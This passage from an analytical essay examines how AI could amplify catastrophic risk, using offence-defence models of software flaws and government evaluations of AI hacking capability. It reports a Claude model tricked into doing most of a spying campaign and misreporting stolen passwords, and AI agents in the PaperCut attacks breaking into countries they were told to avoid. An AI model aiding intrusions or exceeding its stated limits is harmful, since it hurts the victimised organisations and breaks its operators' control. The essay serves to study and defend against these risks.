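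AI could make a civilisation easy to destroy by amplifying the capacities of states. Bostrom noted in 2019 that advances in AI, remote sensing and drones already threatened the deterrents of countries with small nuclear arsenals. He also describes a race to build superintelligent machines, in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose its lead to a more reckless rival. A ruler with automated police and robot workers might be able to kill much of the population without causing a revolt or an economic collapse. Bostrom adds that such a ruler would have less reason to do so because they would already be secure and rich.

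In a Type-2b vulnerability, nobody can devastate civilisation alone, but a great many people each gain by doing a little damage. Bostrom's example, "worse global warming", is a climate so sensitive that emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of three. He suspects that half the world's people would contribute to this kind of devastation to save perhaps less than 1 per cent of their income. AI could create the same pattern by amplifying what ordinary people and companies can do. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be one case, since no single company does much harm by replacing its staff.

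The remaining category, Type-0 or "surprising strangelets", covers accidents. In Bostrom's example, a physics experiment starts a reaction that turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists think the chance is negligible, but their calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield six megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. An AI system could cause a Type-0 disaster without amplifying anyone's bad intentions if its developers had checked it with ordinary care and wrongly believed it was safe.

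Wide access to AI mainly increases the danger from individuals. If only a few governments and companies had powerful AI, that danger would shrink, but the danger of a first strike or a reckless race would remain.

### Skill as a safeguard

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, is a well-known early warning about what individuals could do with powerful technology. It contrasts twentieth-century weapons with genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Nuclear weapons needed rare materials and secret information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to need large facilities. Joy wrote of the new technologies that "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them", and he called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction. He most feared things that copy themselves,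 because an engineered organism can multiply after its release, unlike a bomb, which explodes once.

More than a quarter of a century later, no individual has used these technologies to cause mass destruction. Joy went too far in suggesting that knowledge would be enough, since making a biological weapon still takes materials and practical skill. With nuclear weapons, the difficulty of getting fissile material has protected us much more than the secrecy of the design. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, and quotes Ted Taylor, an American weapons designer who thought a crude bomb was alarmingly simple to make for anyone who already had the plutonium.

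Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, revived Joy's warning in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He argues that mass destruction takes both motive and ability, which rarely occur together. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the skill and patience. AI could change this by giving the loner the expert's ability.

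Amodei admits there are exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician, sent bombs through the post and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who worked on biological defence, apparently carried out the American anthrax attacks of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. A member trained in virology had also led the cult's failed attempts to produce anthrax and Ebola.

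Aum's failure suggests that money, determination and a scientific education were not enough. Amodei responds that AI can do more than supply facts. Over weeks or months, it could help someone work out why a step had failed, much as technical support helps a person with a broken computer. Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 led him to think that AI might already double or triple the chance of success in some relevant areas, though Anthropic sells the systems it tested.

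There is some evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict the idea that skill and murderous intent rarely go together. Amodei replies that the people who succeed at difficult attacks will be able, even if most people who want to kill are not. This is a good explanation for successful attackers, but a weaker one for recruits who never carried out an attack.

### From 10,000 capable people to ten million

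To turn a count of people with both skill and motive into a yearly risk, suppose each capable person attempts a catastrophe with a probability of one in a million a year, independently of the others. If N people are capable, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^N.

This is about 1 per cent with 10,000 capable people and about 99.995 per cent with ten million. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the true probability.

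Most attempts may fail. The attacker may botch the work, the police may intervene, or doctors may contain the outbreak. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the chances are much lower:

| Capable people | Expected attempts a year | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1% |
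| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

A yearly chance of 9.5 per cent adds up to about 63 per cent over a decade. If the number of capable people grew a thousandfold, from 10,000 to ten million, defenders would have to cut the success rate by the same factor, from one in 100 to one in 100,000, to keep the risk the same.

The change is even larger under Amodei's argument. Suppose the original 10,000 are experts who attempt catastrophe at a tenth of the rate assumed above because they have more to lose. They would make an average of one attempt every thousand years. If AI then gave the same ability to ten million ordinary people, each with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of trying, attempts would become 10,000 times as frequent, although the number of capable people would have grown only about a thousandfold.

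But the rate of one in a million may be far too high. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide, but he offers no measurement. Members also wouldn't all try every year. If 8,000 people were all capable and each made an attempt once in 50 years on average, there would be 160 attempts a year worldwide. If only ten million people, chosen at random, were capable, the chance of at least one attempt in a year would be about 18 per cent. If one attempt in 100 succeeded, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be about 0.2 per cent.

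Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that few people would want to carry out a biological attack. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent men. It might also require months of patience, even with AI's help. He would bet that an attack won't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible. He still thinks this is flimsy protection, because ideologically motivated terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have been very patient, and because the methods killers choose change over time. In the United States, serial killers became less common in the 1990s and mass shootings more common, with no new technology to explain the change.

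If killers imitate each other, their attempts are not independent. One famous attack could inspire several more within months, and defenders who can handle one outbreak may not be able to handle five. Failures can also be linked. If ten attackers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 10 per cent. If all ten follow the same plan, which has a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance is only 1 per cent. An AI system that gave everyone the same wrong instructions would therefore be much less dangerous than one that helped each attacker correct their own mistakes.

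Reducing the number of people who want a catastrophe might help less than one would expect. Bostrom estimates that halving this group, the apocalyptic residual, would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because we know so little about how destructive a black ball would be. Suppose the number of attackers needed for devastation could be anywhere from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number needed falls between the residual's new and old sizes, which has about a 5 per cent chance. If the range is one to a thousand, the chance is about 10 per cent.

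### Would the cure be worse?

Bostrom thinks that stopping technological development altogether is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe. Since he also doubts that anyone can change human motives enough, he concludes that general protection against black balls would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance.

For policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI analyses the recordings and alerts human officers, who can send the police or a drone. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He argues that global governance is also needed, because a single country that refused to watch its citizens could be the source of a pandemic that killed billions elsewhere.

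Even a very accurate system for detecting people who plot mass murder would flag many innocent people. Suppose 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are plotters, and the system identifies all of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. It would flag about 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every plotter. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning people at that ratio.

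Mass surveillance and world government could also create new catastrophes. A despot could use surveillance to detect any rebellion before it began. If a world government fell under the control of a bad ideology, no outside country would be left to show people a better way to live. Surveillance at home would do little to stop governments from attacking each other, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Protection against individuals could therefore make a first strike by a state more likely.

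Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance leads to totalitarian rule and totalitarian rule makes more people want to destroy everything. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution, so the size of the effect is unknown. But he is surely right that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group of people. Amodei also warns that overreacting to the threat of AI-assisted terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. Joy preferred to give up the most dangerous technologies, but he conceded that checking whether everyone had done so would mean losing some privacy and freedom.

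Bostrom accepts that a surveillance system kept in reserve would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who gained control of it. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before it could operate. He would still consider building it in advance, because a vulnerability might appear within days while the system would take years to build. But he says his paper leaves out most of the arguments against surveillance and world government, and that he has not settled whether either would be desirable overall. His argument is a reason in favour of both, and the more likely the hypothesis is to be true, the stronger that reason is.

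Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to begin with partial measures, such as background checks for people who work in certain laboratories, better tracking of key materials and equipment, and limiting made-to-order DNA production to a few closely monitored companies. These measures would be useless against a weapon made from glass and a battery, and he warns that their protection might be temporary. But as long as a biological weapon requires specialised equipment and supplies, governments can monitor the laboratories and suppliers instead of the whole population.

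## If attackers and defenders gain equally, who benefits?

The calculations about would-be mass killers assumed that a fixed share of attempts would succeed, however many people became capable of making one. Defenders will have AI too, but even if they gain exactly as much as attackers, the gains might not cancel out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in computer security, and notes that the answer depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards.

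Some older definitions of the offence-defence balance imply that equal gains would favour neither side. Sean Lynn-Jones, a scholar of international security, defined the balance in 1995 as the ratio of an attacker's spending to a defender's that the attacker needs to win. If a state needs $3 million of forces to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million, the balance is three to one, and $6 million should be just enough against $2 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this ratio often changes as both sides invest more.

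### More soldiers on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a conflict with a contest success function, a formula for the attacker's expected success given the attacker's effort, A, and the defender's effort, D. Effort might mean money, soldiers or hours of searching, and success might mean land captured or computers disabled.

Suppose a border has ten crossings, each with room for 1,000 attackers, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender they meet. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its soldiers evenly. With 1,000 soldiers on each side, the defender has 100 at each crossing. The attacker sends everyone to one crossing, loses 200 and gets 800 through. With 3,000 on each side, the attacker fills three crossings, loses 600 soldiers at each and gets 1,200 through in total. With 5,000 on each side, the defender has 500 at each crossing, which is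 enough to stop all 1,000 attackers who fit there.

When both armies grow equally, the attacker benefits first because it can concentrate its extra soldiers where the defence is thin. Eventually the defence has no thin points left and the attacker has no room to concentrate more soldiers, so further growth favours the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They think France might have done better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, partly because cost had discouraged France from extending the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts, along the Belgian frontier.

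### Ten flaws in a program

Their software model applies the same idea to flaws that let an outsider break into a program:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

Here N is the number of flaws in the program, and A and D are the attacker's and defender's efforts, in units that each find one flaw on average. The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws, the smaller of N and A. The defender misses a share of the flaws equal to (N − min(N, D)) / N. Multiplying the number the attacker finds by the share the defender misses gives E[S], the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about. Security specialists call these zero-days, because the defender has had no days to fix them.

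With ten flaws and equal effort, the formula gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so most of the attacker's discoveries remain useful. Equal gains help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, after which they help the defender. If there are ten flaws and each side goes from finding two to finding four, the expected number the attacker can still use rises from 1.6 to 2.4. If each side goes from finding five to finding all ten, that number falls to zero. Once the defender has found all ten, the attacker has none left to use, even if it searches twice as hard.

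The defender benefits later than these averages suggest, because one flaw may be enough to break in. If each side finds exactly eight of the ten flaws at random, the attacker finds at least one that the defender missed in 44 cases out of 45. If each finds nine, the attacker still finds a flaw the defender missed in 9 cases out of 10.

The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern still holds if discoveries overlap more than chance would predict, or if searching has diminishing returns. The formula also assumes that once the defender finds a flaw, every computer is repaired at once and the flaw becomes harmless.

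### Why missile defence may be different

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee the pattern. First, a defender who fully covers a weak point must be nearly safe there. Second, the defender must be able to cover every weak point with enough effort. Third, at some lower level of effort, the attacker must be able to get well ahead at one or more weak points. Fourth, the attack must achieve something if it succeeds at any weak point, and almost nothing if it fails at every one.

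Missile defence probably fails the requirement that the defender can cover everything. In a simple model, the expected number of hits on a ship is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A),

where A is the number of attacking missiles, D is the number of interceptors, P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q is the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it. Suppose P is 0.5, Q is 1 and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile. A quarter of the missiles then get through, so eight missiles score two hits and 80 score 20. The ship is no larger, so ten times as many weapons on both sides leave it much worse off.

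To escape this, the defender would have to fill every path to the ship with interceptors, which would get in each other's way and might destroy one another. Drones might do better, because they can hover near the ship, coordinate their movements and stop several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think a large enough swarm of defensive drones could eventually win, though they are far from certain.

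The argument so far concerns larger numbers of a familiar weapon or tool. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), the same researchers caution that new kinds of force are much harder to predict, partly because both sides have to discover the right tactics by trial and error. If AI invents a new kind of attack, it may change both the formula and the numbers that go into it.

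### A fourfold gain for everyone

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, April 2026) treats a program's open flaws as a queue. New flaws join the queue, and each one leaves when a defender repairs it or an attacker first exploits it. Attackers exploit more flaws when more are open, while defenders have a fixed capacity for repairs. An "AI amplification factor" multiplies these rates.

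Without AI, five flaws arrive per unit of time, defenders can repair 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06. If AI multiplies both sides' capacity by four, attackers exploit 8.24. If only the attackers have AI, they exploit 13.23.

Attackers exploit about 41 per cent of flaws in both cases. The rise from 2.06 to 8.24 occurs because flaws arrive four times as fast, at 20 per unit of time instead of five. Multiplying every rate by four speeds up the whole process without changing the share of flaws exploited. Yun and colleagues describe the rise under equal scaling as faster than proportional in their introduction, but in their example it is exactly proportional. The increase would still matter to a hospital, which would suffer four times as many break-ins a year, but it depends on there being four times as many flaws.

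When only attackers have AI, the share they exploit rises to about 66 per cent, which may be too low. If 20 flaws arrive and attackers exploit 13.23, defenders would have to repair the other 6.77, but they can still repair only 2.5. The case without AI has a smaller mismatch of the same kind.

AI might speed up attack and defence more than it increases the supply of flaws. If flaws kept arriving at five per unit of time while both sides became four times as fast, defenders could repair ten, twice as many as arrive. The queue would usually be short or empty, and under the model's rules attackers would exploit only about 0.1 flaws per unit of time. The same fourfold gain would then cut break-ins by about 95 per cent.

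Spare capacity also makes a large difference in Yun and colleagues' own figures. In another of their examples, where 100 flaws arrive per unit of time, attackers exploit 6.79 when defenders can repair 100, but only 0.29 when defenders can repair 200.

### When attackers attract more attackers

In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, October 2026), several attackers can gather around the same flaw. Each active attacker attracts others, and more arrive on their own. Each exploits the flaw once and then leaves. The defender has to discover the flaw and then work through a queue of repairs. Etcibasi and Koksal worked on both this model and the previous one, so the two models are not independent.

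The attackers' growth rate is the rate at which each one attracts others minus the rate at which each exploits the flaw and leaves. The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if this growth rate is lower than both the defender's discovery rate and its effective repair rate, which is its repair capacity minus the rate at which new flaws arrive. If either rate is too low, a few flaws stay open so long, and attract so many attackers, that the average becomes infinite, though a typical flaw would still have a limited number of exploits. Real attackers run out of targets or lose interest, and the average stays finite in a version of the model in which interest fades.

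In their numerical example, Cosandal and colleagues double four rates. On the attackers' side, these are how quickly attackers attract others and how quickly new ones arrive on their own. On the defender's side, they are the discovery rate and the repair capacity. They leave unchanged how quickly new flaws appear and how quickly each attacker exploits one. The last two rows below apply their formula to other ways of doubling:

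| What doubles | Attacker growth | Discovery | Effective repair | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| The four rates in their example | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | No limit |
| Those four and the exploit rate | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | About 7 |
| Every rate | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

At the start, each attacker attracts others at a rate of 0.40 and leaves at a rate of 0.25, so growth is 0.15. Doubling only the attraction rate gives 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, nearly four times the original growth. The defender's discovery rate only doubles, to 0.50, so attackers overtake it. Repair is now much faster than it needs to be, but faster repair can't help with flaws the defender hasn't found.

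If each attacker also exploits flaws twice as fast, the expected number falls to about seven, because an attacker in the model leaves after one success and so has less time to attract others. This figure is not very reassuring, since a real criminal group with a working method would probably use it again. "Equal gains" is also too vague to predict the outcome, because the expected number can fall by four-fifths, stay the same or grow without limit, depending on which rates double.

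Defenders should improve discovery and repair together. Cosandal and colleagues show that, when the two rates have to share a fixed total, the best split makes the discovery rate equal to the effective repair rate.

### Does the supply of flaws run out?

Garfinkel and Dafoe's defender wins in the end because the program has only ten flaws. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, also accounts for new flaws introduced by software updates and changed settings. If no new flaws appear, faster searching eventually leaves no more to find. Otherwise, defenders have to repair flaws, on average, at least as fast as they find them, or the backlog of known flaws keeps growing.

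Suppose a company's software contains 1,000 hidden flaws, and updates add ten more each week. Staff find 1 per cent of the hidden flaws each week, also ten, and can repair 20. AI then lets them find 4 per cent a week. They find about 40 in the first week, more than they can repair, so a backlog forms and grows to about 225 after half a year. As the number of hidden flaws falls towards 250, discoveries fall back towards ten a week, and the backlog clears after about 70 weeks. The company ends up with a quarter as many hidden flaws as it had before. If updates added 25 flaws a week instead of ten, the backlog would never clear.

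Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove a related result about attacks on AI systems themselves. The defender will eventually block every attack if the number of possible attacks is finite, each has a lasting chance of being discovered, repairs work, and later changes don't undo those repairs. If the number of possible attacks grows without end, the defender can eventually block any particular attack, but at every moment some other attack may still work, and a patient attacker needs only one.

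Any estimate of how close current software is to running out of flaws relies on judgement. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* estimates that Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, and earlier models and tools have together probably found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code Mythos Preview has reviewed. If attackers and defenders each found 75 per cent independently, Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula would leave about 19 per cent of the flaws known only to attackers, which is below the peak of 25 per cent but still far from safe.

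### Do both sides find the same flaws?

A defender gains most by finding the flaws that attackers also find. If each side finds five of ten flaws at random, the attacker will know of 2.5, on average, that the defender doesn't. If both find the same five, the attacker will know of none that the defender doesn't, even though neither side has found the other five.

Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that an attacker is unlikely to have found any particular software flaw that a defender finds, so defensive searching achieves little. They note that later evidence supports him but is not conclusive. They also suggest that attackers and defenders may find more of the same flaws if they use automated tools than if people do the searching, which would help defenders.

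*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models on 95 real flaws, gives some idea of how much AI searches overlap. The best model found 65 of the flaws in four passes, while one pass from each of the four leading models would be expected to find 68. On average, one pass found 68 per cent of what the same model found in four, and 62 per cent of the flaws that models found were missed in at least one pass. These figures imply that when one pass finds a flaw, another pass by the same model misses it about a quarter of the time. That is far more overlap than chance would produce, but an attacker using the same model as the defender could still find something new. AI had already found every flaw in the test, so the overlap may be lower for flaws that are harder for AI to find.

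A defender with a weaker model may miss many more flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three other models three attempts each at six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found three of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that the overlap between what attackers and defenders find depends on both sides having similar models. Attackers can also reduce the overlap deliberately, and *Vulnerabilities and exploits* notes that they already concentrate on code that defenders' automated tests do not cover.

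### Repairs that take time to install

AI may speed up writing a repair much more than installing it. Suppose attackers need 20 days to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack, while defenders need 10 days to write a repair and 20 more to install it everywhere. Computers are then exposed for 10 days. If AI makes both the attackers and the writing of the repair four times as fast but leaves installation unchanged, attackers need 5 days and defenders need 22.5, so computers are exposed for 17.5 days. If installation also became four times as fast, the exposure would last 2.5 days.

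*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, summarises modelling by Lohn and Jackson (2022) that supports the same conclusion. If both sides could write their attacks and repairs instantly, 30 per cent more computers would be exposed after 100 days than without the new technology. Installing repairs five times as fast would lower the peak number of exposed flaws by about 25 per cent. The average delay may understate the danger, because Yun and colleagues found in records of open-source projects that some repairs take much longer than most.

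After a break-in, defenders often have to detect an intruder who is already moving through the network. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models the outcome as depending on how fast defenders detect the intruder relative to how fast the intruder gets past each layer of defence. If both speed up equally, this ratio stays the same, but a small shift in it has a large effect. If an intruder has a 50 per cent chance of getting past each of ten layers unnoticed, about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If the chance rises to 60 per cent, about one in 165 does. Defenders can also improve the ratio by slowing the intruder down, for example by locking accounts after failed logins or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

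### What would have to be measured

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula suits a program that changes little and whose owner can repair every copy quickly, while the queueing models suit software that keeps changing or whose repairs have to wait for staff. Choosing between them for a real system requires at least an estimate of how many flaws the system has and how fast new ones appear. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* says nobody yet knows how many flaws there are, how easy they are to find, whether AI will find the subtle ones, or how much attackers coordinate.

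Two separate searches of the same code can give a rough count of its flaws. If the first finds 60, the second finds 50, and 30 appear in both, the second search caught half of what the first did. It probably caught about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 100. The searches should use different methods, because two searches with the same AI model would overlap too much and make the total look too small. Repeating the count after each update, once staff have repaired the known flaws, would show how fast new ones appear.

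If researchers recorded separately when someone discovers a flaw, writes the repair and installs it on each computer, they could see which step AI speeds up. They could then compare AI's effect on these steps with its effect on attackers, and use a separate amplification factor for each rate instead of a single one. To test the October model, they would also need to know whether attackers attract others to a flaw, how long the growth lasts, and how often each attacker strikes.

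The overlap between attackers' and defenders' discoveries is probably the hardest to measure, since attackers don't publish theirs. Defenders could estimate it by having one team play the attacker and search where it expects the defending team not to look. After each real break-in, they could also check whether any defender already knew about the flaw.

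## What has AI changed in computer security so far?

Attackers and defenders have both used AI long enough to provide evidence of what it does for them. The attackers' gains are better measured, mainly because governments want to know what a new model can do before criminals have a similar one.

### Breaking into simulated companies

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of new AI models since 2023. Many of its tests are puzzles in which a model must break into a single system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

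A real break-in takes many steps on many computers. To test whether models can carry one out, AISI built a cyber range, or simulated network, called The Last Ones. The attacker starts with access to a fictional company's network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

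AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview was finishing the range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had failed. With so few attempts, luck could explain the rise from three to six, but it could hardly explain the change on the expert-level puzzles in a single year.

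AISI also estimates the length of tasks that the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year instead of nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

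These doubling times are less exact than they look. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer be used to find the model's limit. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, so the results understate what models can do with more tokens. But the February figure changes little when any one model is left out, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

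In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no way in planted by its builders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

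### What a test network leaves out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defenders and did not penalise a model for actions that would set off alarms. In a defended network, staff who notice an intruder can cut off the computer it is using and change the passwords it has stolen. A model that needs 15 hours for an attack has to stay unnoticed, or act faster than the staff, for much of that time.

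Zero Energy was more realistic, with automatic protection on its computers and a separate machine for administrators, but it still had no security team. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several other weaknesses. The computers lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login details, because the feature didn't work well with the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so the result is weak evidence of whether they could have got in from the internet. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such work.

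Some of the differences make real networks easier to attack than Zero Energy, which had no forgotten old servers and no employees for an attacker to trick. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks on their own. He also warned that the test doesn't show the models could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

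Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a less one-sided result from a test on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent of the easy challenges, 15 per cent of the medium ones, 17 per cent of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human judgements of difficulty are only a rough guide to how hard a task is for AI.

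### From espionage to print servers

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude models to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and presented it to Claude as a legitimate security test. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. This account comes from Anthropic itself, which published few technical details that outsiders could use to check it.

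The evidence is much better for a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. GreyNoise, a security company that observes attackers through a network of decoy computers, published a timeline of it. PaperCut released a fix for two flaws on 27 August. On 31 August an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, downloaded the versions from before and after the fix and compared them to see what had changed, which revealed where the flaws were. The attacker used AI to write an attack, tested it in a small practice network, and took control of a real server in Australia just under four hours after starting.

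The next morning hundreds of AI agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end they had compromised at least 440 installations of PaperCut in 48 countries. GreyNoise's figures match those that Cosandal and colleagues cite to motivate their model of attackers and defenders racing each other, but its breakdown also shows how unevenly the attack went:

| How far the attacker got | All installations | Education | Industry and utilities | Government | Healthcare |
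|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke in | 440 | 204 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| Collected login details | 280 | 129 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Collected secrets stored by the system | 147 | 67 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Took full control of the network | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker took full control in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. Good security explains part of this, and in one case a web firewall stopped the agents altogether. But the attacker also left many victims alone after the first break-in, so we can't infer from this figure how many networks would have resisted a serious second attempt. Where the agents did take full control, they needed between 5 and 144 minutes. The low numbers for hospitals and utilities probably reflect who buys PaperCut, so they aren't evidence that these organisations were safer.

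The attacker ran the agents on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rather than a leading American one, inside Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents. GreyNoise told SC Media that the agents did the overwhelming majority of the tasks autonomously (*PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*). They also broke into organisations in countries the attacker had told them to avoid, including nine organisations in South Africa and five in Brazil.

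Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a second account based on files the attacker had left exposed, finds that AI mainly saved human effort. The software could attack up to 200 systems at once and retry each failed attack up to 100 times. A skilled team could have done each step without AI, but would have needed many more people to keep track of hundreds of half-finished break-ins.

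### Hacking tools that anyone can download

Other attackers no longer have to build such software themselves. In July 2026 a developer published ARTEX, a free program that takes a goal in ordinary language and has AI agents carry out the attack. It was meant for authorised security tests, but criminals and spies were using it by August. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that it lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once, and that some attackers gained privileged access within three hours of choosing a target. The developer withdrew it in October, but copies kept spreading. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet.

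ARTEX works with many AI models, and attackers mostly choose cheap Chinese ones that rarely refuse. Attackers have used it against South Korean banks, exposing the personal data of about 67,000 people. Such campaigns can have far more targets than confirmed break-ins. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that a Chinese group used ARTEX to try to enter more than 2,250 customer networks through one backup service. Investigators have confirmed at least 162 break-ins, or about 7 per cent. Another Chinese group attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. Low success rates matter less when AI lets attackers make each attempt with little effort or money.

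CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the American government's cybersecurity agency, finds that ARTEX and similar tools increase the speed and number of attacks but use the same techniques against the same flaws as before. CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations.

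The known criminal campaigns have so far relied on cheaper models and familiar methods, which well-maintained networks can often stop. That may not last, because AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses about Zero Energy's defences, design experiments to test them and build their own tools. No model had done this on AISI's earlier test ranges.

### What defenders have found and repaired

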